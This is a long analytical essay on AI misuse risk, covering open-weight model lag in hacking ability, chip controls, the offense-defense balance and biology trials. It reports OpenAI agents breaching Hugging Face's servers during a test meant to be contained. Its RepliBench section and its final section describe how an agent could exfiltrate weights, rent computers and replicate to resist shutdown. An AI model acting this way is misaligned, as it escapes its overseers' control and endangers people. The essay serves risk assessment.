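A developer can also copy some of a model's abilities without getting its weights, through distillation, which means sending the model many questions and training another model on the answers. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford University trained the smallest LLaMA model on 52,000 examples generated by an OpenAI model, for less than $600. The resulting model, Alpaca, seemed to follow instructions much as the OpenAI model did.

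The resemblance was partly superficial. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained this way picked up ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge. Distillation works best when the model being trained is already strong, so it helps a capable competitor more than it helps an amateur.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, can also only pass on abilities that show up in those answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), jointly tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to The Decoder, Kimi K3 beat earlier open-weight models but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin at exploiting software flaws, and distillation may explain why. If Kimi K3 learned partly from hosted models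 that refuse to write attacks, it would have had few examples of that skill to learn from. This is only a guess, but if it is right, refusals on hosted models might slow the spread of dangerous skills even when they don't stop general ability from spreading.

Developers have trouble preventing distillation because it can look like ordinary use spread over many accounts, and because new accounts can soon replace the ones they close.

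### The falling cost of a given ability

Even if no weights leaked and nobody distilled anything, other companies would eventually work out how to train models as good as today's best, and at a lower cost. Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. If a training run costs $300 million now and the cost halves at that rate, a run with the same result will cost about $5 million in four years. An ability that only a giant company can afford today might therefore come within a midsize company's budget, which is the case described in Bengio's poll.

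Estimates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, suggest that some open-weight models took far less computing power to train than earlier models of similar or lower capability. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The original GPT-4 scores 126, and DeepSeek-V3.2, an open-weight model from December 2025, scores 146. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only a fifth as much computing power for training as OpenAI used for GPT-4. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026, came within two points of GPT-5 with about an eleventh of the computing power, though the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. These developers could build on published research, and perhaps on the outputs of hosted models, so not all of the reduction in computing power came from their own discoveries.

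Running costs also fall. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, compares the cost of using different models on hacking tasks that they solve every time. Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, while GLM-5.2, released four months later, cost $6.12. Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, released five months later, cost $0.28. These figures are based on advertised prices, which may not reflect the cost of running the models, and tasks that a model never fails are presumably among the easier ones.

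### How far open-weight models are behind

Capability lag is the time between a leading model reaching an ability and an open-weight model matching it. On one set of programming problems, described in *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, more than a year passed before an open-weight model, Meta's Llama-3-405B, matched GPT-4. The first really capable open-weight model trained to reason at length before answering came only four months after OpenAI released o1-preview, a model of the same type, although it didn't fully catch up.

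Several organisations have since measured the lag. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates that Epoch published between 2025 and 2026, and AISI has measured the lag in hacking.

| What the measure covers | Published | Average or range of the lag |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | October 2025 | About 3 months |
| General ability, since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| Hacking, open-weight models of January to September 2025 | July 2026 | 6 to 10 months |
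| Hacking, models of 2026 | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

A short lag can make open-weight models seem closer to the frontier than they are, because the lag measures how long ago the best hosted models were equally good. Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index. Gemini 3 Pro, a hosted Google model, had passed that score five months earlier. But three days after Kimi K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. Epoch AI found an average gap of eight points in early 2026, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the same caution about another index, on which GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind but nine points below the best hosted model.

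The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, so a change in the average lag from three months to four is weak evidence of a real increase.

For a would-be attacker, the lag in dangerous skills matters more than the lag in general ability. AISI gave models 70 short hacking tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best hosted models from four months earlier. AISI also ran the models as agents in simulated networks. One simulation was a 32-step attack on a company's network that AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the weaker and still older Sonnet 4.5. Open-weight models may be further behind at completing a long attack than at its separate steps, and Bengio's argument depends on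 an agent that can complete one. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence than the short tasks because there were fewer simulations.

AISI warns that its results measure the lag only in hacking, not in other abilities such as biology, and don't predict whether open-weight models will match the much larger jump that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. CAISI had likewise found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for hacking at its release, but still significantly weaker than the strongest hosted American models.

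*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's analysis of the model, concludes that GLM-5.3 has strong abilities of the kind that had led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in one test of building attacks on a web browser's software, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. By that measure, an open-weight model almost caught up with Mythos Preview in about four months.

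Others have also tested GLM-5.3, which is useful because Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for restricting such abilities. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for Epoch AI, Barry estimates that the model is further behind, based on a broader set of hacking tests. Irregular saw similar progress in hosted models beginning with GPT-5.2, which came out eight months before GLM-5.3.

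Irregular also found that memorisation affects many such tests. When it asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in public software, code the model had memorised during training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs examined. Such a test can overstate a model's ability to find new flaws. Irregular saw the same thing in hosted models, so memorisation casts more doubt on the models' measured skill than on the gap between them. All the measurements put the lag at several months, but none supports a more exact figure that applies to every dangerous skill.

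### What a few months buy

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare. The members of Project Glasswing, for example, had about four months between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of GLM-5.3 to look for flaws.

Finding a software flaw protects users only once they have installed the fix, and a published fix can reveal the flaw to attackers. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3 on security fixes for the Firefox browser that its developer, Mozilla, had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, using about $1,000 of computing for each. If defenders use the lag to publish thousands of fixes and users install them slowly, attackers with a downloaded model may be able to turn those fixes into attacks.

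How useful a lag is depends on what people need to do during it. Four months is plenty of time to update a browser, which can install its own fixes. It's probably too little time to replace a waterworks' control systems, and far too little to build factories that could make vaccines against an engineered disease.

The length of the lag also depends partly on whether companies choose to publish their models' weights. Meta made its Llama models open-weight but released Muse Spark, in April 2026, only as a hosted model. If the leading Chinese developers also stopped publishing weights, the lag would grow even if their research went just as well. But they would all have to hold back, because one company could end the delay by publishing a dangerous model.

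### What a downloader still needs

Someone who has the weights still needs hardware to run them. A 500-gigabyte model needs at least seven of the 80-gigabyte chips common in data centres, which few people own but many can rent. People willing to wait longer for output can use fewer chips. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

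Running costs would stop few attackers. AISI let each model process up to 100 million fragments of text in one simulated attack. At advertised prices, this cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek made the least progress. Even with an Opus model, a hundred attempts would cost about $8,500.

Skill remains a more serious limit, and it is harder to measure. Kumari describes an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers used GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller version of the model, to build an attack from publicly known flaws. This took the model eight hours, cost $20.40 and needed only 20 minutes of an expert's attention. A novice might not know which flaws to choose or recognise that the model had gone wrong. The experiment therefore shows that experts can now do much more in a day, but it leaves open how much a beginner could do.

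A person who downloads a model escapes the developer's monitoring and bans. If they rent chips to run it, the rental company can close their account, but it usually knows much less about what the agent is doing than the developer of a hosted model would. A person who owns the chips doesn't depend on either company.

### Why chip controls affect training more than use

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend limiting access to computing power, for example through export controls. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Such controls are much better at stopping people from training a leading model than from using one.

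A common approximation is that training a model takes six arithmetic operations per weight for each fragment of text, and running it takes two. Suppose a model uses 100 billion weights at a time and trains on 10 trillion fragments. Training then takes 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, close to Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. Running the model on 100 million fragments, the limit in AISI's simulated attack, takes 2 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations, 1/300,000 as many.

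If a chip performs 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, the training run would keep about 1,900 chips busy for three months, while the attack would need the equivalent of one chip for 14 hours. Real systems run models less efficiently than this, and a large model has to be spread over several chips, but neither factor comes close to offsetting a 300,000-fold difference. A government that might notice a company buying thousands of chips would be very unlikely to notice one person renting eight for a weekend.

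Chip controls still limit how many agents a person can run at once. Ten thousand agents, each doing as much work as the one in this example, would need 140,000 chip-hours, and running them for months would take a data centre or a great many stolen computers. So the controls offer some protection against an attack that needs many agents, but very little against one that a few good agents can carry out.

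In his Senate statement, Bengio argued that publishing the most advanced models would make controls on computing power ineffective, because copies would be on countless machines. This is largely true of the published model. The controls can still delay the next, more capable model if its developer can't get enough chips. But Chinese companies trained GLM-5.3 and most of its closest open-weight rivals after the American restrictions began, so the controls have at most slowed those companies.

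### The dispute over open release

People who want limits on open release mostly accept that it has been good for science and for smaller companies. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger and colleagues (2023) argue that the risks may still outweigh the benefits for some very capable models. They suggest getting many of the same benefits in other ways, such as giving outside researchers special access to a model without publishing its weights. Like Hendrycks and colleagues, Bengio wants proof of safety before release, and he would leave the decision to a regulator instead of a company's chief executive. The main reason these writers give is that copies of a released model can't be withdrawn, whereas a regulator that wrongly delays a model can still allow it later.

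Supporters of openness reply that defenders need these models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself while OpenAI's agents were attacking it. A company under attack may have to show a model a lot of malicious software, which a hosted model's filters might block. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says that systems which stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. A hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

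Both may be right about different defenders. Hugging Face employs people who can start using a new model during an emergency, and most hospitals do not.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argued that the debate should focus on marginal risk, the risk a technology adds beyond what people could already do without it. A study that finds a model will explain something dangerous has not shown that the model adds danger, because the explanation may be in any library. To assess marginal risk, they proposed that researchers identify a specific threat, the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. Researchers would then look for evidence of added risk, ask how hard it would be to defend against, and state their assumptions. Kapoor and colleagues applied this test to earlier studies of misuse and concluded that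 the research was not good enough to establish the marginal risk of open models.

That was a fair criticism of much of the evidence in early 2024. But the test can also show that a model adds risk. Kumari reports that GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4% of 100 difficult tasks, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 failed every time. That is a measurable gain for someone who previously had access only to GLM-5.2. An intelligence service with its own experts would gain less, so marginal risk depends on the attacker as well as the model.

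Comparing a new model only with those already published can let the danger grow through small increases. In 2025 OpenAI could point out that its open-weight model added little to what people could already do with published models. If each developer is allowed to add 10% to the danger because the last one did, ten releases will multiply it by about 2.6, though no single increase looked large. The least cautious developer then raises the baseline for everyone else. Comparing each model with those available on a fixed date, as well as with its latest rivals, could avoid this, but a developer could still truthfully say that withholding its own model would achieve little.

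The marginal risk test does not resolve Bengio's main worry. He was concerned about future models that could enable a catastrophe nobody could otherwise cause, and the first such model would by definition have a very large marginal risk. Supporters of openness can reasonably demand evidence that a given model is that dangerous. The evidence would have to come from tests before release, because afterwards it would be too late to act on it.

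The objection that proponents of limits take most seriously is that limits concentrate power. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that trying to keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority could become an "overcorrection" and help a totalitarian government entrench itself. Bengio wrote in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that if only a few laboratories are allowed to work on the most dangerous systems, the people who control them may hold excessive power. There is at least as much reason to fear a government that has the only powerful AI as a genocidal individual who has one.

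Bengio proposes a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies, funded mostly by governments, that would share their progress with one another but not with the public. If one laboratory lost control of an AI or came under a bad government, the others would have systems of similar strength. This would spread power more widely than a monopoly does, but it would also give thieves more places to steal the weights from. If each laboratory had an independent 2% chance per year of having its weights stolen, a network of ten would have an 18% chance per year of at least one theft. The network would therefore need better security than most companies claim to have.

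In a later talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio said that the question of open models was not black and white, because there are many levels of access. A developer could give the weights to a few vetted laboratories first, or publish a model only after defenders had used it for a year. Weights shared with a few recipients can leak to the public, as LLaMA's did. Delaying publication avoids this risk as long as the developer keeps the weights to itself, but it works only if rival developers delay too. The Next Web reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models does not so far cover open ones.

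## Whether defences would stop a deliberately harmful AI

An attacker who runs their own copy of a capable model has escaped its developer's controls. But the attacker's agent still has to get past the defences of hospitals, banks, laboratories and governments, many of which will be using AI too.

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist and a co-winner of the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Hinton, made this objection in June 2023 in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian website. The interview came before a public debate in which he and Bengio took opposite sides. LeCun agreed that bad actors might misuse AI, but said that this had been true of every technology and that people had always had countermeasures. He argued that if bad actors had powerful AI, the good people, who are more numerous and better funded, would have more powerful AI. He pointed out that social media companies already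 relied on AI to take down terrorist propaganda.

LeCun also argued that nobody would want dangerous machines, so nobody would have a reason to build them, "except if you have bad intentions". Bengio was worried about that exception, so LeCun's answer to it depends entirely on defence.

In *Scrutinizing Meta's Top AI Scientist*, LeCun told the journalist Perrigo that it would be "my good AI against your bad AI", with the good AI acting like the police or an army. Perrigo objected that police and armies have a monopoly on the use of force, which they would lose if anyone could download powerful AI. LeCun replied that Americans can buy guns anywhere. That is true, and the United States has survived it, but one gunman can kill only so many people before the police arrive. Having more good AIs than bad ones would be little protection if a bad AI's first attack could kill a million people.

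A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter about Bengio's May essay made the objection more precise. The reader argued that a rogue AI able to overwhelm the humanity of 2023 might not overwhelm a humanity with its own superhuman or nearly superhuman AI, and that Bengio had not addressed this possibility. That was true of the essay, but statement D of Bengio's poll a month later did cover defence.

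Defenders may fail even with more people and money than an attacker, because the attacker can choose one target while they have to protect all of them. Suppose defenders have 1,000 times the attacker's resources but must divide them evenly among 100,000 organisations. Each organisation then has a hundredth of what the attacker can use against it. If defenders can instead share their work, as when a software company repairs a flaw for all its customers, they can use nearly all of their resources to protect every target. LeCun's argument is therefore much stronger where one defence can protect everybody.

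### Defending targets instead of restricting models

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor make a more detailed case for relying on defence in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They argue that whether a request is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. In their example, an attacker uses AI to write an email that tricks an employee into giving up a password. Looking up the employee, writing a persuasive message and logging in are all ordinary tasks. Only the attacker's own program connects them, so nothing in the request to write the email shows whether it is for marketing or theft.

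They conclude that the main defences should be placed where attacks arrive. Email filters, browsers that block malicious websites, and operating systems that limit what an attacker can do with a stolen password all work whether a person or an AI is behind the attack. For biological weapons, they would concentrate on screening people who buy the materials. These defences would also protect against a misaligned AI that nobody had told to do harm, so investing in them would reduce both dangers in Bengio's formula.

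Kapoor and Narayanan's follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), compares AI with earlier computer threats. Automated tools have for years been better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anybody can download them. These tools helped defenders more than attackers because defenders had deeper access to their own systems. When self-spreading programs and teenage hackers first brought down large websites, companies responded with better browsers, faster repairs and rewards for people who reported flaws, and nobody restricted access to computers.

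They also argue that restrictions are brittle. If society relies on keeping dangerous models scarce and somebody finds a much cheaper way to train one, that protection disappears all at once, while stronger defences would remain.

This is a good argument for spending more on defence, but the history they describe is less reassuring about a catastrophe. They say attackers had the advantage for a while before defenders learned from the damage. Society can learn that way from attacks on websites, but it may not get the chance after an attack that kills a large part of the population. The older tools also only found flaws, whereas an agent can exploit them and decide what to attack next.

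Kapoor and Narayanan concede that AI could again upset the balance between attackers and defenders, and that the transition won't be smooth by default. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended. They also expect AI to spread slowly through the economy because organisations take time to change how they work, but they point out that attackers don't have to wait for this. Slow adoption, which they find reassuring about jobs, is therefore a reason to worry about defence, because attackers may be using a new ability long before hospitals and most other targets are.

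### Bengio's replies

In his June FAQ, Bengio accepted that safe AI could help with defence. He worried most that somebody might find a better training method that, with existing data and computing power, produced an AI far ahead of all the others. The first people to have it would hold "something like dynamite". Good AI systems could then outnumber the bad one and still be too weak to stop it.

This reply applies better to large organisations than to lone attackers, because the people most likely to make such a leap have the best researchers and the most chips, and they mostly work for large companies and governments. A lone murderer with a downloaded model will usually be some months behind them. He could get the leading system only if he worked for its developer, stole the weights or found a method that was cheap to use. Bengio himself thought that organisations developing dangerous AI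 in secret would probably have less money and fewer top scientists, which is close to LeCun's point.

In *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, written about a year after the FAQ, Bengio answered the claim that good AI would win because there are more good people. He wrote that the outcome depends on the balance between attack and defence, and that a rogue AI could choose a method that strongly favours the attacker. His main example was a biological weapon, which someone could develop quietly and release all at once while defenders were still looking for a cure. Bengio thinks armies have rarely used such weapons mainly because they might infect their own side. That risk wouldn't deter an AI trying to eliminate humanity, or a person who wanted to die with everybody else.

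He also argued that a good owner doesn't guarantee a good AI. If nobody can make a very capable AI reliably do what its operators intend, millions of well-meaning people with such systems may add to the danger instead of protecting one another. OpenAI's agents gave a small example when they attacked Hugging Face during a test their operator meant to be contained.

How closely a defensive AI must be aligned depends on what it has to do. A model that searches a company's code for flaws can be useful without being fully aligned, since a programmer can check each flaw before accepting a repair. The members of Project Glasswing have used AI to find flaws on a large scale, although no one has proved the models safe. An AI that had to pursue a faster and cleverer opponent across the internet would need far more freedom, and people would have less time to check its decisions. Bengio's reply is persuasive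 about this second kind of defence, which would be most necessary against the superintelligent attacker he had in mind.

A well-behaved defensive AI would face restrictions that its opponent could ignore. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that defensive AI has to obey the law. For example, it could not break into thousands of private computers without legal authority to remove a hostile program. But acting legally also has advantages. A hospital can openly hire experts, buy the best models and call the police, while its attacker has to hide.

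### Laboratories for defence

Bengio wanted governments to pay for defensive AI instead of trusting that it would appear. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, he called research on countermeasures humanity's "Plan B" in case regulation failed. He proposed independent laboratories whose only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI, and whose rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computing power. It would also have links with a global body such as the United Nations, so that a few rich countries did not control the results.

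He rejected a commercial version because investors would want the laboratories to win customers and keep discoveries from one another. An AI that can't act by itself, for example, is safer but has fewer commercial uses. He was also wary that governments might use the work against rivals or political opponents, so he wanted several democracies to agree on the funding and the rules.

The laboratories would keep their work from the public because a rogue AI could read anything they published and plan around it. Bengio also expected a rogue AI to come from the latest published research, so laboratories with unpublished methods could stay ahead of it. They would still share safe applications, such as new medicines, with everyone.

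Defences would be hard to keep secret while also protecting the likely targets, because millions of organisations would have to install each new software defence, and attackers could study it as they study published security fixes. The AI that finds the flaws would be easier to keep secret than the repairs.

The proposal narrows the disagreement between Bengio and LeCun. Both expect that defenders with better AI could stop a harmful one. LeCun assumes good people will build that better AI because they outnumber bad people and have more money, whereas Bengio thinks companies have too little reason to build it and that somebody has to organise the work in advance.

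### Why the balance differs by field

The balance of attack and defence is how hard it is to cause a given kind of harm compared with preventing it. If a million dollars spent on attacks forces defenders to spend a hundred million to stay equally safe, the balance favours attack. AI can change this balance by making either side's work cheaper, and the effect may differ between computer networks and disease.

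The reader who criticised Bengio's essay argued that attackers would have a long head start if, for example, an AI with an IQ of 200 could destroy the world but only one with an IQ of 300 could protect it. But the capability lag also gives defenders a head start, which Toner calls an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

One can compare the two head starts by counting both from the month when the best hosted model can first carry out an attack. Defenders are exposed if developing and installing a defence takes longer than attackers need to get a model with the same ability. The months in this table are invented.

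| Target | Until AI can provide a defence | To install the defence | Until attackers have the ability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser that updates itself | 0 months | 1 month | 6 months | Ready 5 months early |
| Waterworks with old control systems | 0 months | 24 months | 6 months | Exposed for 18 months |
| System that only a more advanced AI could protect | 12 months | 1 month | 6 months | Exposed for 7 months |

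If the attacker, rather than the defender, makes the leap Bengio describes, defenders lose their six-month lead and even the browser is exposed for a month. Better defensive AI would not help the waterworks, which needs its equipment replaced. Kapoor and Narayanan's advice to invest in protecting weak targets would help there much more than relying on better AI, as LeCun does.

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists nine lasting advantages for defenders of computer networks. Defenders decide how the network is laid out, can watch what happens on it, and can add resources where they need them. An attack takes time and has to get through every layer of defence. Defenders also outnumber attackers, and a resilient organisation can keep working after a break-in. Attacks are illegitimate and risk escalation, which matters most to states.

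An agent might reduce some of these advantages. It can work through a network faster than a human intruder, leaving defenders less time to notice it, and many copies can attack at once. Bengio warned in the FAQ that existing defences are designed for a single piece of carefully written malicious code, not a huge variety of programs launched together. But defenders can also use AI to monitor a network at all hours and find flaws before an attacker does. A company can still recover by restoring its systems from a backup if its AI and staff fail to stop an attack.

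Defenders have fewer options once an engineered disease is spreading, and they can't reverse deaths the way they can restore data from a backup. If infections double every five days, they increase about a millionfold in 100 days unless people's behaviour or immunity slows them. A brilliant AI might design a vaccine in an afternoon, but making it and giving it to everyone would still take much longer.

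Defenders are in a much better position before the release. An attacker has to get materials and equipment and do difficult laboratory work without attracting attention, and defenders can intervene at each stage. Kapoor and Narayanan recommend better screening of orders for synthetic biology products and tracking access to dangerous materials. Bengio similarly suggested in his FAQ that suppliers should require buyers to register as trusted people. People can support these measures whether they want AI itself to remain widely available or to be restricted.

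An attacker can choose the field with the weakest defences, so defences that are strong on average are not enough. If five fields each had an independent 95% chance of withstanding a determined attempt, the chance of all five withstanding one would be about 77%.

### The simulated company network

AISI's simulated attack on a company, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI reports that the model also succeeded in 73% of separate hacking tasks at the hardest level, and that no model could do any of these tasks before April 2025.

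A newer version of the model did better the following month. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it took over the company network in six of ten attempts. It also completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts. No model had finished this simulated attack on an industrial control system before.

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of how often a model would succeed. With three successes in ten, the true rate could plausibly be from about 7% to 65%, and with six it could be from 26% to 88%. The difference between the two versions on the company network could therefore be due to chance, though a model could not have finished a 32-step attack by chance alone.

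But Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos's offensive capabilities and limits* notes that the simulated company's network had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that the agent faced no consequences for setting off an alert. The test therefore left out several advantages that defenders normally have, such as the chance to notice an attack because it is slow or noisy.

The simulation is therefore strong evidence for an earlier premise of Bengio's argument, that agents can carry out long and harmful tasks, but weak evidence that defences would fail against them. It comes closer to showing what would happen at a small hospital with nobody watching its network at night. According to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*, AISI was already building harder tests with active defences.

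The break-in at Hugging Face gives some evidence about how well defences work on a real network. OpenAI's agents reached dozens of Hugging Face's servers, although the company had people and software to defend them. The agents caused nothing like a catastrophe, but they weren't trying to cause one.

Sceptics also have some real-world evidence. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests, and that some people pointed out that GPT-5.5's release did not lead to a disaster. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who expected an immediate collapse. It is weaker evidence about a downloaded model with the same abilities, because OpenAI hosts GPT-5.5 and can cut off people who misuse it.

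### Novices in a laboratory

A biological attack can fail because the attacker lacks laboratory skill, even if no defender notices the attempt. Researchers can test whether AI would remove that obstacle by comparing the laboratory work of beginners given an AI model with that of beginners without one.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices had either access to language models or only the internet. The main outcome was completing a set of laboratory tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2% (about four people) succeeded, compared with 6.6% (about five) of those without.

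The trial provides no evidence that those models could turn beginners into competent biologists. It suggests that the hands-on skill Aum Shinrikyo lacked was still hard to get from text. However, so few people finished in either group that the result is very uncertain. By a rough calculation, it is compatible with AI having doubled the success rate or cut it by more than half.

The trial also can't show how much later models would help. The participants used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much stronger ones. A better model might notice from a photograph that an experiment was failing, or give advice that a beginner found easier to follow. It might also make little difference, if the main problem is a lack of manual skill. Finding out would require another trial, and its models may be out of date by the time the results appear.

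A trial with novices also does not measure how much AI could help a trained biologist, who already has the manual skills and may lack only knowledge of one subject. Trained biologists who want to kill people are much rarer than novices who do, but they would need less help.

### A hundred attempts

Even excellent defences can fail if enough people try to get past them. If defenders have an independent 99% chance of stopping each attempt, their chance of stopping all of 100 attempts is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. If their chance of stopping each one is 99.9%, their chance of stopping all 100 rises to about 90%. To have the same chance against 1,000 attempts, they would need about a 99.99% chance of stopping each one.

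Real attempts are not independent, which can raise or lower the chance that a defence stops them all. Suppose a defence has a 99% chance of having no serious flaw, in which case it stops everybody, and a 1% chance of having a flaw that lets everybody through. Each attempt still has a 99% chance of failing, but the chance that all 100 fail is also 99%, rather than the 37% it would be if the attempts were independent.

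Defenders can also learn from early attempts. If the first attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding and each later attempt has half the chance of the one before, the probability of stopping all 100 attempts is about 98%. But attackers learn too, and may tell one another what nearly worked. If each attempt is instead 2% more likely to succeed than the one before, the last has about a 7% chance of success, and the probability of stopping all 100 falls to about 4%.

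The same problem affects a defence with several layers. Three independent layers that each stop 90% of attacks would together let through one in 1,000. But if all three rely on the same AI model to recognise an attack, anything that fools the model may get through all of them, and the three would stop few more attacks than one layer alone.

Most successful attacks would not be catastrophic. An agent that gets into a hospital's network may steal records or shut down appointments, which can kill people but does not threaten civilisation. If one in 1,000 successful attacks led to a catastrophe, then 100 independent attempts with a 1% chance of success each would have only about a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. Defenders would also learn what to repair from the other successful attacks.

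Defenders are most likely to get a warning where attackers can cause small harms with the same methods as large ones. Fraud and computer break-ins are like this, and companies see them every day. A pandemic from an engineered germ might come without any smaller attacks first, so defenders might have to stop the first serious attempt without any practice.

### Surviving without an operator

Police can often stop an attack by arresting the person behind it and seizing his computer. This would not work against an agent that could keep itself running elsewhere. Such an agent would need a copy of its model's weights, money to pay for computers or stolen access to them, and the ability to install the model and wrapper on them. It would then have to keep the copies running while the computers' owners, the rental companies and the police tried to shut them down.

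In his FAQ, Bengio gave several reasons it might be hard to unplug a dangerous AI. Software is easy to copy, so there may be no single machine to switch off. People might not notice until late how much power it had gained. Some people might depend on its services and resist turning it off.

Researchers at AISI tested these abilities separately in *RepliBench* (Black and colleagues, 2025), a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. The tasks covered getting resources, copying a model's weights out of a protected system, setting up copies on new computers and keeping them running. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models, had a better-than-even chance of succeeding within ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups. On the hardest versions of the tasks, the number of groups fell to nine.

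The models could rent computers and write programs that spread by themselves. They struggled to pass identity checks at banks and other companies, and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that none of the models was a credible threat to replicate by itself, but that they were improving quickly. Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the conclusion is weak evidence of what the strongest agents of late 2026 could do. Success at separate tasks also doesn't show that an agent could do them all in order while somebody was trying to stop it.

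Defenders would not have to find every copy at once. If each copy survives for 10 days on average and takes 12 days to set up another, most are shut down before they replace themselves, and the population dies out. If setting up a copy takes only 5 days, each produces about two before it is shut down, and the number grows. Companies that rent out computers could stop the spread by finding copies sooner or by making accounts take longer to open.

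Larger models are also harder to hide. A small program can run unnoticed on a home computer, but the most capable open-weight models need several data-centre chips each, and the owner of the chips is likely to notice that they are in use. An agent could switch to a smaller model, but it would then be less competent.

A person who wants the agent to cause harm can help with the tasks that are hardest for it. He can open a bank account in his own name, pass the identity checks and rent the computers before the attack begins. If he has prepared enough accounts, the agent may not need to get any for itself after his arrest. If its task is to help him release a disease, the agent doesn't need to keep running after the release, because switching it off would not stop the infection.
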